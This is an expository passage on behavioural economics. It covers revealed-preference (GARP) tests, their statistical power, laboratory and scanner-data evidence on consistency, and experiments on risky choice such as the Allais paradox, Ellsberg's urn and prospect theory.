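Under these conditions, if the theory is wrong about someone, a finite number of observations can show it.

Dale compares utility theory with Newton's mechanics, which predicts nothing until someone says what forces are acting. For any finite record of positions, speeds and accelerations that particles could have, we can invent a force that fits. By contrast, the claim that no force acts on a particle can easily be refuted, because the particle must then move in a straight line. Two sightings fix its path, and any later sighting off that path would refute the claim.

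### How easily random choice passes

A test can be possible to fail and still be easy to pass. Suppose the buyer with $10 chooses at random each day, so that every way of dividing her money between apples and rolls is equally likely. She contradicts herself only if her Monday basket would have cost less than $10 on Friday and her Friday basket would have cost less than $10 on Monday. This happens when she spends more than two-thirds of her money on whichever good is more expensive that day, both times, as the buyer who failed did when she spent $8 on rolls and then $8 on apples. The chance of this is one in three each day, so she fails with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine.

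The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed measuring how restrictive a theory is by its area, the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. For these two trips, the area of GARP is 8/9, or about 0.89. In 1987, Stephen Bronars drew on Becker's earlier work on random shoppers to introduce a related index of power, the chance that randomly chosen purchases violate GARP. Here it is 1/9, or about 0.11. The two numbers add to one whenever the random purchases are spread evenly over everything the buyer could have chosen. With more trips and goods, the calculation soon becomes too complicated to do by hand, so economists simulate thousands of random shoppers by computer and count how many pass.

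If 95 out of 100 real shoppers passed this test, that would be only weak evidence that people are consistent, because about 89 out of 100 shoppers choosing at random would also pass. Selten's measure of predictive success subtracts the random pass rate, called the area, from the real one, which leaves 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06.

An economist can raise the test's power by observing more trips. If the buyer shops ten times at each set of prices, random choices would pass only about 3 times in 100. The budgets also have to cross, so that each allows some baskets the other doesn't. If the buyer had $25 on Friday, she could afford everything she could have bought on Monday and more. If she spent it all, she couldn't have afforded the same basket on Monday, so she could not fail the test. Records from a period of rapidly rising incomes may contain many such comparisons, and passing all of them is very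 weak evidence that buyers choose consistently.

A test of a more specific theory can also be easier to fail. Suppose that instead of apples and rolls, the buyer chooses how many dollars she will receive if a fair coin lands heads and how many if it lands tails, with the prices as before. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, explains that someone who maximises expected utility and is not attracted to risk will never buy more dollars for the outcome where they are more expensive. A random buyer does so a third of the time each day, so she fails at least five times in nine over the two days. But a real buyer may fail because she likes risk or disagrees about the odds, and her choices may still fit a single ranking.

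A test's power to detect random choices is a limited standard, since few people shop at random. Someone who always spends half her money on apples and half on rolls will pass the test at any prices. Her purchases fit a utility function (the number of apples multiplied by the number of rolls), although she may never have compared two baskets.

### Why more goods make the test weaker

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that the test becomes easier to pass as the number of goods grows, even though we might expect people to contradict themselves more often when the choice is harder. With a fixed number of shopping trips, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as goods are added. In their example of two crossing budgets, the share is 40/49, or about 0.82, with two goods and about 0.95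 with three.

The two-trip example shows why. Suppose that half of the goods cost $1 on Monday and $2 on Friday, and the other half cost $2 on Monday and $1 on Friday. However many goods there are, the buyer contradicts herself only if she spends more than two-thirds of her money on the dearer half both times. If every way of dividing her money is equally likely, the chance of this falls quickly:

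| Number of goods | Chance that random choice fails |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 9 |
| 4 | 1 in 15 |
| 10 | 1 in 48 |
| 20 | 1 in 238 |

A shopper who divides her money at random among 20 goods will probably spend about half of it on any ten of them. Crawford and Tian compare this with tossing a coin many times, where roughly equal numbers of heads and tails are far more common than nearly all heads because there are many more ways to get them. A shopper contradicts herself only if she spends heavily on goods that are relatively expensive at the time, and when there are many goods, few of the possible baskets are that lopsided.

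They prove that the area is at least 1 − C·e^(−cK), where K is the number of goods, C is the number of circles that the purchases could form, and c is a positive number that depends on prices. The proof requires two assumptions about prices, which they measure as a share of the shopper's income. First, the ratio between a good's price on one trip and its price on another must stay within fixed limits, however many goods there are. Second, relative prices must keep varying as goods are added, so that every possible circle includes a comparison between two trips in which the average ratio across all goods exceeds 1 by some fixed margin. In the example above, half the ratios are 2 and half are ½, so the average is always 1.25.

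The theorem describes what happens when there are enough goods, and it doesn't guarantee that each new good weakens the test. For ten trips C is about a million, so the formula may guarantee nothing until the number of goods is quite large. Crawford and Tian therefore also ran simulations. They measured how much prices varied in records of nearly a million grocery transactions by 2,100 Denver-area households between 1993 and 1995, then generated random purchases at prices with roughly that much variation. With ten trips, the area passed 0.9 at nine goods and 0.95 at eleven. With 50 trips, it still reached 0.95 at 20 goods, and many families buy more goods than that in a week.

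Those simulated prices varied a lot, which makes budgets less likely to cross. With 25 trips, the area reached 0.9 at 14 goods, but when Crawford and Tian halved the spread of prices (on a logarithmic scale), it reached 0.9 only at 42 goods. Smaller price differences slow the loss of power but don't prevent it.

The result means that a family's supermarket receipts may satisfy GARP without being much evidence that the family is consistent. Consumers with many goods to choose from can still fail, however. A shopper who spends 80 per cent of her money on whatever is dearest, perhaps because she takes a high price as a sign of quality, would fail the two-trip test with 20 goods as surely as with two. Such behaviour is a tiny share of the possible ways to spend her money, but people might still do it often. If many real shoppers failed a test that shoppers choosing at random almost always pass,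 economists would have found a pattern that needs explaining.

Economists can recover some power by sorting goods into groups. They assume that preferences are separable, for example that the rate at which a shopper will trade apples for rolls doesn't depend on how many shirts she owns. Her purchases then have to be consistent within each group as well as overall. For 24 goods and ten trips, Crawford and Tian put the area without this assumption at 0.9996, so random choices would fail the test about once in 2,500 attempts. The area was at most 0.73 with three groups of eight goods and at most 0.07 with six groups of four. But separability is one more auxiliary assumption. A shopper who buys more rolls whenever she buys soup may fail the stricter test because the economist put soup and rolls in different groups.

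In an experiment, the researcher chooses the budgets and can make sure that they cross. Most experiments of this kind have offered only two goods. Crawford and Tian extended one method of drawing budgets, used by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues in 2014, from two goods to 20. With 25 choices the area was 0.60, compared with 0.99 for budgets based on the grocery prices. They also examined a method that sets each new budget so that the participant can just afford the basket she chose last. This can make a test more sensitive for two or three goods, but with ten goods and 20 choices it gave an area of 0.97, compared with 0.77 without the adjustment. When one price changed sharply, the new budget often lay almost entirely inside or outside earlier ones, leaving the participant few ways to contradict herself.

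## How consistent people's choices are

A family's receipts cover months, during which its tastes may change and it may store food to eat later. Sippel (1994), in *An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, avoided both problems by having people make all their choices in one sitting and consume the goods on the spot.

The participants were 42 students at the University of Bonn, 12 in a first experiment and 30 in a second. Each came to the laboratory alone and had to spend an hour there with nothing to do except consume what she had ordered. She could choose among eight goods: video clips, a computer game, magazines, cola, orange juice, coffee, sweets and salty snacks. Before the hour began, she filled out ten order sheets with different prices and budgets, and a computer did the arithmetic. A draw from a bingo cage then decided which order she would get. Because any sheet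 could be drawn, she had a reason to fill out all of them carefully. Most students spent 30 to 40 minutes on the task.

Five students in the first experiment and 19 in the second violated GARP, which is 57 per cent of all the students. In the first experiment, 11 of the 12 students violated the Weak Axiom. But Sippel had given them the same budget twice, with prices and income both 15 per cent higher the second time, and six of the 11 failed only because they then chose a different basket. Those choices don't violate GARP, since the students may have liked both baskets equally.

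The students did not choose at random. They never ordered goods they disliked, however cheap, and several switched between cola and orange juice depending on the price. In the second experiment, the median student violated GARP only once, out of 45 pairs of choices that could have conflicted.

Other experiments with many goods also found that many people violated GARP. Mattei (1998), in *Full-scale Real Tests of Consumer Behavior using Experimental Data*, asked about 450 students and readers of a consumer magazine to choose among eight goods, mostly school supplies, at 20 budgets. The goods and money were real, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants violated GARP. Février and Visser (2004), in *A Study of Consumer Behavior Using Laboratory Data*, offered residents of a French city six kinds of orange juice at five budgets, and 29 per cent violated it.

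### Chips, juice and tokens

Tests with two goods need less arithmetic, so even young children can take them. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry gave schoolchildren and undergraduates in Oregon 11 lists, each with three to seven combinations of bags of potato chips and boxes of juice. The participants circled the combination they liked best on each list, and received one of their 11 choices. Only 26 per cent of second graders, who are about seven years old, made no violations, compared with 62 per cent of sixth graders, who are about 11, and 65 per cent of undergraduates. Sixth graders with better mathematics scores were not significantly more consistent.

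Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, treated generosity as something people buy. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. In one decision, a student had 60 tokens, each worth 10 cents if she kept it and 20 cents if she gave it away, so giving the other student a dollar cost her 50 cents. In other decisions, giving a dollar cost her up to four dollars.

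Only 18 of the 176 students violated the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which tests whether choices are consistent. But only 40 kept everything for themselves in every decision. The experiment is therefore evidence against payoff maximisation for more than three-quarters of the students, but against consistency for only about a tenth.

| Experiment | Participants | Goods | Budgets | Violated GARP | Random choices that would violate it |
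|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sippel | 12 and 30 students | 8 | 10 | 42% and 63% | 61% and 97% |
| Mattei | about 450 adults | 8 | 20 | 30–50% | 99% |
| Harbaugh and colleagues | 31 second graders | 2 | 11 | 74% | 98% |
| Harbaugh and colleagues | 42 sixth graders | 2 | 11 | 38% | 98% |
| Harbaugh and colleagues | 55 undergraduates | 2 | 11 | 35% | 98% |
| Andreoni and Miller | 176 students | 2 | 8 or 11 | 10% | 78% or 95% |

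The last column shows the power of each test. Harbaugh and colleagues' figure is based on random mixes of their participants' actual choices, a somewhat more realistic kind of random choice. Few of the students dividing tokens failed, and differences in power do not explain this. Five of the 34 who faced 11 budgets (about 15 per cent) violated GARP, in a test almost as powerful as Sippel's second. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that people may have clearer preferences about sharing than about snacks.

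### How large a violation is

A shopper whose inconsistent choices waste a cent fails GARP just as one who wastes half her income does. Economists therefore also measure the size of a violation, usually with Afriat's efficiency index.

The buyer in the earlier example spent $10 on apples and rolls on Monday and $10 on Friday. Each day, the other day's basket would have cost $8. Her choice on Friday implies that she prefers Friday's basket. She could have bought it for $8 on Monday but spent $10 on one she apparently liked less, so she wasted a fifth of her money. Her efficiency index is 0.80. To calculate it, we ignore any preference that depends on a small difference in cost, and raise the threshold until the contradiction disappears, which here happens when we ignore savings of up to 20 per cent. An index of 1 means that she made no violations, or that a tiny change in her choices would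 remove them.

The money-pump index measures how much a trader could earn from the shopper's inconsistency. The trader buys her Friday basket for $8 on Monday and sells it to her for $10 on Friday. He also buys her Monday basket for $8 on Friday and sells it to her for $10 when Monday's prices return. He makes $4 on sales of $20, so the index is 0.20.

The two measures can diverge. Suppose Monday's basket had cost $9.90 on Friday instead of $8. Afriat's index would rise to 0.99, because ignoring a saving of 1 per cent would remove one of the two conflicting preferences, and with it the contradiction. The trader would still make $2.10 on sales of $20, so the money-pump index would be about 0.11.

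Sippel counted how many of the 42 students remained inconsistent as he ignored larger savings:

| Savings ignored | Students still inconsistent |
|---|---|
| None | 24 (57%) |
| Up to 0.1% | 18 (43%) |
| Up to 1% | 11 (26%) |
| Up to 5% | 4 (10%) |
| Up to 10% | 2 (5%) |

Most of these students violated GARP, but nine out of ten came within 5 per cent of satisfying it. This refutes the claim that each person's choices fit a single ranking exactly, but seems to support the weaker claim that they nearly do. Mattei's participants show the same pattern, with fewer than 4 per cent failing at the 5 per cent threshold.

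That threshold is only a convention that Hal Varian suggested. Sippel adds that we can't tell how much a violation matters to someone without knowing her true ranking, which is what we were trying to discover.

A more serious problem is that random choices often come close to satisfying GARP too. Mattei found that most inconsistencies disappeared once he allowed for nearly optimal behaviour, but that a model of random choice then did almost as well. Sippel (1996) concluded in *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency* that tests which tolerate even a little waste have no power to detect purely random demand.

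The number of goods helps to explain this. Suppose the buyer with $10 divides it at random on both trips. Ignoring savings of up to 5 per cent lowers her chance of failing only from 1 in 9 to 1 in 11 with two goods, but from 1 in 238 to about 1 in 940 with 20. Random baskets of many goods cost much the same on either day, so when her choices conflict, the possible saving is usually small.

Nearly consistent choices are better evidence when there are only two goods. The second graders in Oregon had an average efficiency of 0.93, and the two older groups averaged 0.96 and 0.94, whereas random choices from the same lists, with each option equally likely, averaged 0.65. Even the seven-year-olds were therefore much closer to consistency than random choices would be. Mattei's 4 per cent does not support a similar conclusion about adults choosing among eight goods.

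### Patients, shoppers and savers

Before Sippel, economists had tested revealed preference in a psychiatric hospital where patients earned tokens for work and spent them in the hospital's store. In 1973 Raymond Battalio and colleagues reported on 38 patients who faced large price changes from week to week. Half of them behaved inconsistently, but errors in counting the goods could have explained all but two of these cases. Sippel points out that such errors may also have made some inconsistent patients look consistent.

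Supermarket scanners record purchases more accurately. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum used scanner data to study households' food shopping (described in Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013, *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*). They introduced the money-pump index, which measures how much a trader could earn from a household's inconsistent choices. Many households were inconsistent, but a trader could have earned little from them. Mark Dean and Daniel Martin found a similar pattern in a large panel of households, where inconsistencies were common but mostly small.

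These results agree with the laboratory results but are harder to interpret. Having guests or buying during a sale can make a consistent household fail the test, and the example with 20 goods suggests that even households choosing at random might rarely fail by much.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran an experiment with a large Dutch sample and compared people's consistency scores with their income, education and wealth. People with higher incomes were more consistent, as were more educated people, younger people and men. A score one standard deviation higher, which is a typical difference between people, was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth.

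Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of people's decisions affects how much wealth they build up. If so, the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory. But the experiment did not test whether making people more consistent makes them richer. Another trait, such as patience with numbers, could improve both their scores and their savings.

### What a failure proves

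In 2004 the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued that economists are not justified in drawing conclusions about preferences from these tests, even in a laboratory. An economist observes choices, but consistency is a claim about how people rank their options. To infer a participant's rankings from her choices, the economist has to assume that he knows what the participant believed, that her tastes stayed the same, and that she saw the options as the economist described them.

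Each assumption could have failed in Bonn. A student might have decided halfway through the order sheets that the laboratory's coffee was probably bad, or lost interest in video clips after imagining 40 minutes of them. She might also have enjoyed getting a bargain, so that cola at a low price and cola at a high price were different goods to her. In any of these cases, she could have violated GARP even if her ranking was consistent at every moment.

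Grüne-Yanoff also thinks people can have good reasons to break the rules that economists impose on choice. Sen gave the example of someone who wants to confuse the observer. Sippel replies that nobody would have this motive in a well-designed experiment. But other motives can still affect people's choices. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their test on economics professors and graduate students, who knew the theory. They cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they wanted. Most chose as much as possible of a single good, because they knew this would let them pass.

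Experimenters can still check many of the possible excuses. Sippel's students could revise almost any order before the draw, so a student who changed her mind about coffee could correct her earlier sheets. In the second experiment, 11 students made changes, and none ended up with more violations as a result.

Sippel also tested whether students violated GARP because they were ordering strategically. In the second experiment, he adjusted the later budgets so that each student could always afford her first basket again. A student who knew this might have ordered something she didn't want on the first sheet to get larger budgets later. He told only half the students about the adjustment. Eight of the 15 who knew violated GARP, as did 11 of the 15 who didn't, so strategic ordering does not explain the failures.

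To see whether writing errors caused the violations, he changed the students' orders one at a time, raising the quantity of one good and lowering that of another to keep the cost the same. Students with many violations still failed. Changing one order was sometimes enough for those with only one or two violations to pass, so an occasional writing error may explain some of the milder cases.

Andreoni and Miller examined the assumption that people always want more. In some extra decisions, they fixed each student's points and let one student choose what a point was worth, from nothing to ten cents. If she had ten points and the other student had 130, choosing ten cents would give her $1 and the other student $13. About 23 per cent of those tested were sometimes willing to give up their own money to reduce the other student's. A GARP test based on the assumption that they wanted more for both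 people could have misjudged them.

In nearly all these experiments, the random draw reveals a participant's preferences only if she treats each sheet as though it were the only one. This assumption is close to the independence condition in expected utility theory, which people sometimes violate.

Grüne-Yanoff is right that a failure doesn't show which assumption was false, but he goes too far in concluding that we learn little or nothing about preferences from the tests. A defender who blames changing tastes for the results in Bonn has to suppose that tastes changed within about half an hour among students who could revise their orders. If tastes are that unstable, assuming a stable ranking is of little use for prediction, even if nobody has refuted the assumption.

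### What a pass proves

A shopper can pass a test of rational choice by luck. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) compare a shopper whose choices on ten grocery trips pass the test to a student who passes a ten-question exam by guessing. Earlier work measured a test's power by how often it would catch someone who chose at random. Gauthier and colleagues ask how many observations are needed to catch someone whose behaviour departs from rational choice by a given amount, whatever form the departure takes.

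They assume that a small change in prices or income never causes a very large change in purchases. Observations at enough randomly selected prices then show roughly what the shopper would buy at all the prices in between, so any rational pattern of buying that fits the observations must be close to her real one. If her real pattern is far from every rational one, none will fit, and she will fail the test. A rational shopper will always pass, however many observations we make.

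This means that, with enough data, a pass rules out departures above a certain size, with a known probability of error. But to calculate that size, an economist must know how sharply the shopper could respond to prices, which is hard to find out. Gauthier and colleagues say their results show what is possible in principle and are not yet a ready-made procedure.

People who pass a consistency test may do so with little reasoning, even when they don't pass by luck. Andreoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniel Burghart, Paul Glimcher and Stephanie Lazzaro in which very drunk participants still chose fairly consistently. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 43 per cent of the students followed one of three simple rules exactly: 40 kept everything, 25 always gave both people the same amount, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more for them. Each rule fits a utility function, which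 for the students who split equally is the smaller of the two people's payoffs.

Andreoni and Miller estimated utility functions from the students' choices and used them to predict the results of other researchers' experiments, with good success. This is better evidence for their model than the students' passing the consistency test. It supports the claim that people have stable patterns of giving, which unrestricted utility maximisation could not predict, but it doesn't show how people decide. A student who splits equally out of habit makes the same choices as one who carefully weighs every possible division and always settles on an equal split, so researchers couldn't tell them apart by offering them more budgets.

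## Choices between risky options

The students who divided tokens knew exactly what each division would bring. When outcomes depend on chance, economists usually assume that people maximise expected utility. This requires a consistent ranking of the options and also independence, the condition that replacing one prize in a gamble with a better one always improves the gamble. Independence rules out some combinations of choices that a person with a consistent ranking could make. The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous of these combinations in 1953.

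### Allais's two questions

Allais asked his readers to imagine two decisions, with prizes in francs.

| Question | Option | Chances |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | 100 million for certain |
| First | B | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | C | 11% chance of 100 million, 89% chance of nothing |
| Second | D | 10% chance of 500 million, 90% chance of nothing |

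Many people choose A because B carries a small risk of missing out on a fortune. The same people often choose D, because a 10 per cent chance seems almost the same as an 11 per cent chance and D's prize is five times as large.

Unless she is exactly indifferent, no one who maximises expected utility can make both choices. Let u(100) be the utility of 100 million francs, and so on. Choosing A over B implies:

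u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

If we subtract 0.89u(100) from both sides, this becomes:

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

Choosing D over C implies:

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0)

If we subtract 0.89u(0) from both sides, this becomes:

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100)

The second and fourth lines contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that the paradox therefore has nothing to do with disliking risk. An economist can explain one cautious choice with a curved utility function, but no curve fits both choices.

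The American statistician Leonard Savage showed how independence applies to the options by restating them as a raffle with 100 tickets. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 to 11 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 12 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Within each question, both options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets are no reason to prefer A to B, or C to D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Someone who chooses A should therefore choose C. Savage had chosen A and D when he first saw the problem, but after drawing up the table he decided D was a mistake and switched to C. Allais thought it was perfectly reasonable to choose A and D.

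Choosing A and D is consistent in the sense the earlier tests used, because a person could rank the four options A, B, D, C from best to worst and always follow that ranking. The choices conflict only with the extra condition that economists add for risk.

A defender of expected utility can redescribe the outcomes, as we could with the last apple on the tray. Getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune may feel worse than getting nothing from a long shot. If so, u(0) differs between B and D, and the contradiction disappears. This defense is empty if the theorist decides after each choice how much regret the person must have felt. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) makes the idea definite by having utility depend on what the other option would have paid, with falling short of that amount counting for more than beating it by the same margin.

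In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a simpler problem, another form of which Allais had also invented. The first choice was between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. The second divided both chances by four, to 25 per cent for 3,000 and 20 per cent for 4,000. In the first choice, 80 per cent of participants took the certain 3,000, but in the second, 65 per cent preferred the chance of 4,000 (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026, *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*). If we set u(0) at zero, the first preference implies u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000) and the second implies the reverse. Economists call this switch the common-ratio effect, and the switch from A to D the common-consequence effect.

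### Ellsberg's urn

Allais told people the probabilities, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a choice in which some of them are unknown. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. But if yellow also wins in both bets, most prefer black or yellow, which they know total 60 balls, to red or yellow.

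The first bet suggests that they think red is more likely than black. The second suggests the opposite, since yellow adds the same probability to both options. No set of probabilities fits both bets. Suspecting that the organiser put in very few black balls doesn't explain the choices either, because someone who believed that would bet on red the first time and on red or yellow the second. People seem to dislike not knowing the odds, and expected utility theory doesn't account for that.

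### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

A finding by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic threatens consistency itself. They published it in 1971, using pairs of bets like this one:

- The safer bet wins $4 with a chance of 35 in 36, and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot wins $16 with a chance of 11 in 36, and otherwise loses $1.50.

When people are offered a safer bet and a long shot, each worth about $3.85 on average, many say they would rather play the safer bet but name a higher price for the long shot. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet, but would sell it for $3.80 and the long shot for $5. If she values each bet the same as its selling price and prefers $5 to $3.80, she should prefer the long shot, which contradicts her choice. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot every time they had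 chosen the safer bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote in 1979 that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations for the reversals. For example, people might have been careless because no real money was at stake, indifferent between the bets, or distrustful of the experimenters, since psychologists had a reputation for deceiving participants. They controlled for every explanation from economic theory they could find, and the reversals persisted. People who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot 56 per cent of the time when the money was imaginary and 70 per cent of the time when it was real. The opposite reversal was much rarer, at 11 and 13 per cent.

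Grether and Plott concluded that people might not be optimising in any way, even when making simple choices. They still advised economists to keep the theory for the time being, because no rival covered nearly as wide a range of behaviour.

To give people a reason to name their true price, Grether and Plott compared it with a randomly drawn offer. Economists later found that this procedure works only for people who satisfy independence, so those who reversed might have had a stable ranking that wasn't an expected-utility ranking. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used a method that did not rely on independence, and they attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to circular preferences. Most came from people overpricing the long shot, probably because a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar prize.

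This means most people do not have circular preferences among bets, but it still leaves a problem for a theorist who wants to infer preferences from behaviour. If people rank bets one way when asked for a price and another way when asked to choose, the theorist has to say which ranking reflects their real preferences.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to account for choices like these, and published a revised version, cumulative prospect theory, in 1992. The theory changes expected utility in two ways.

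First, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not by their total wealth. A common form of the value function is:

- v(x) = xᵃ for a gain of x
- v(−x) = −λxᵃ for a loss of x

If a is less than 1, each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. If λ is greater than 1, a loss matters more than an equal gain. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. Someone with those values would refuse an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10.

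Second, people weight outcomes by a function w(p) of the probability p, which typically exaggerates small chances and understates large ones. One version is:

w(p) = pˢ / (pˢ + (1 − p)ˢ)^(1/s)

If s is 1, the weight equals the probability. Suppose a is 0.8 and s is 0.7, as in one of Echenique and Tserenjigmid's simulations. We can then work out two choices:

| Option | Value of prize | Weight | Value of option |
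|---|---|---|---|
| $12 for certain | 7.30 | 1 | **7.30** |
| 50% chance of $30 | 15.19 | 0.457 | 6.95 |
| 20% chance of $12 | 7.30 | 0.256 | 1.87 |
| 10% chance of $30 | 15.19 | 0.168 | **2.55** |

This person chooses the certain $12, but switches to the $30 when we divide both chances by five. Using the true probabilities, she would have chosen the $30 both times, by 7.60 to 7.30 and by 1.52 to 1.46. She switches because the weight she gives a chance falls by more than half when the chance drops from 100 to 50 per cent, but by only about a third when it drops from 20 to 10 per cent.

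By the same numbers, she would value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at about $2.69, more than its average payoff of $2.50, but a 90 per cent chance at $18.37, less than its average of $22.50. The pattern reverses for losses, so she would pay extra to avoid an unlikely loss but gamble to avoid a likely one. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern.

In prospect theory, a person still chooses the option she ranks highest. If her reference point is fixed, the theory drops the independence axiom but keeps maximisation, which fits Ostapiuk's complaint about the kinds of psychology that economists accept. But Kahneman and Tversky also showed that rewording a problem can shift the reference point and change the choice. The theory doesn't specify where the reference point will be, so a theorist who picks it after seeing the choice can explain many different choices.

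### What happened when others repeated the experiments

In 2020 an international team gave 17 of the 20 original problems from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currency. Across all countries combined, 16 of the 17 problems gave the same result as before, though most of the effects were smaller. The evidence was weakest for the claim that people's attitudes to risk reverse between gains and losses, and one comparison testing it held up in only three countries.

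The team also compared each person's answers to related problems. Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of these pairs of answers and expected utility for about 44 per cent. Two choices with two options each can come out in four ways. Expected utility typically allows two of them, and prospect theory allows those two and one more. People who answered by tossing a coin would therefore fit expected utility about half the time and prospect theory about three-quarters of the time. Subtracting these chance rates, as Selten suggested, gives prospect theory a score of about 0.16 and expected utility about −0.06. Prospect theory still does better, but by a smaller margin than the original percentages suggest. Kahneman and Tversky had also picked problems on which they expected expected utility to fail, so the 44 per cent figure doesn't show how often it fails elsewhere.

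The original Allais problem has fared worse. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The results depended on several details of the design:

- **Stakes.** Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller asked members of the Dutch public about imaginary prizes of up to about $5.7 million, and 49 per cent violated expected utility. With a top prize of about $28, 21 per cent did so when the money was imaginary and 26 per cent when it was real. Among students playing for the smaller sums in a laboratory, fewer than one in ten did.
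- **Presentation.** In an experiment by John Conlisk, violations fell from 50 to 28 per cent when he described the gambles as a series of steps.
- **Probabilities.** In Allais's version, moving from A to B shifts 11 percentage points away from the middle prize, ten of them to the top prize and one to nothing. When experimenters split the shift evenly, people tended to make the opposite switch and choose B and C. In one such experiment 56 per cent did.

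Blavatskyy and colleagues regard a theory that fits nine out of ten people as remarkably successful, which is fair for students choosing between small stakes in a laboratory. But expected utility rules out both A with D and B with C, so people who show the reverse pattern still violate it. The reversal is at least as much of a problem for prospect theory, whose usual form predicts A with D.

### Whether noise could explain it

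People often answer differently when they face the same choice twice, and this alone can produce something like a common-ratio effect. Suppose someone maximises expected utility and prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but random errors lead her to pick the certain sum only 80 per cent of the time. Dividing both chances by four, to 25 and 20 per cent, also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If her errors follow a bell curve and are as large as before, she will pick the $3,000 option only about 58 per cent of the time. She seems more willing to take risks, although her preferences satisfy independence throughout.

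Christina McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024). They asked 900 people online for the amounts that would make two options equally attractive, and found no systematic preference of the kind Kahneman and Tversky's choice problem suggests.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise can bias valuations too. They propose counting only cases in which the majority switches from one option to the other, because shrinking a difference should push choices towards 50 per cent but not past it. They applied this rule to the 143 experimental designs that Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) collected in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*. The common-ratio effect appeared in 41 per cent of the designs and its opposite in 7 per cent. In McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments,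 each pattern appeared 10 per cent of the time.

A more lenient rule allows for almost any noise. For example, two-thirds of a group might prefer the certain sum and always pick it, but choose at random once the chances are small, while the other third always take the larger prize. The majority would then switch to the larger prize even though everyone's underlying preferences satisfy independence. Hardly any experiment refutes expected utility under this rule. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated people who followed prospect theory with the numbers in the table above, plus some random error. The lenient rule detected violations of expected utility 3 times in 10,000, while the majority rule detected them 9,727 times.

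They also found that somebody who follows prospect theory will usually look like an expected-utility maximiser. Of 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances, only 383 would make her switch, and in all of those the options were close in average value. That explains why experimenters who test a few well-chosen combinations find the effect more often than those who test a wide range.

In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) gave 2,102 people problems covering 20 combinations of probabilities. In one problem, people chose first between a certain $27 and a 90 per cent chance of $35, and then between the certain $27 and a mixture of those two options, with a 90 per cent chance of receiving the $27 and a 10 per cent chance of receiving the riskier option. Under expected utility, people must rank such a mixture between the two options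 it combines. The study found the classic effects near the probabilities used in the classic experiments. Over much of the range, however, people showed a weak common-ratio effect and a strong reversal of Allais's common-consequence effect, and they preferred mixtures to both of the options combined. These results together contradict expected utility, but also prospect theory and the other leading alternatives.

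Noise probably explains some of the evidence against expected utility, but not all of it. Another problem with the rival theories is that theorists built them around a few famous examples.

### Mistakes or preferences

People who violate expected utility may not want to. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes each contained $25 and 10 were empty. Sometimes participants would receive the contents of one box drawn at random, which made the set a lottery. At other times they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, $22.50, in a version Oprea called a "mirror". The mirror involves no risk, so any valuation other than $22.50 is a mistake.

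On average, people undervalued the mirrors with many full boxes and overvalued those with few, much as they did with the lotteries. People who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it most with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make when something is hard to value.

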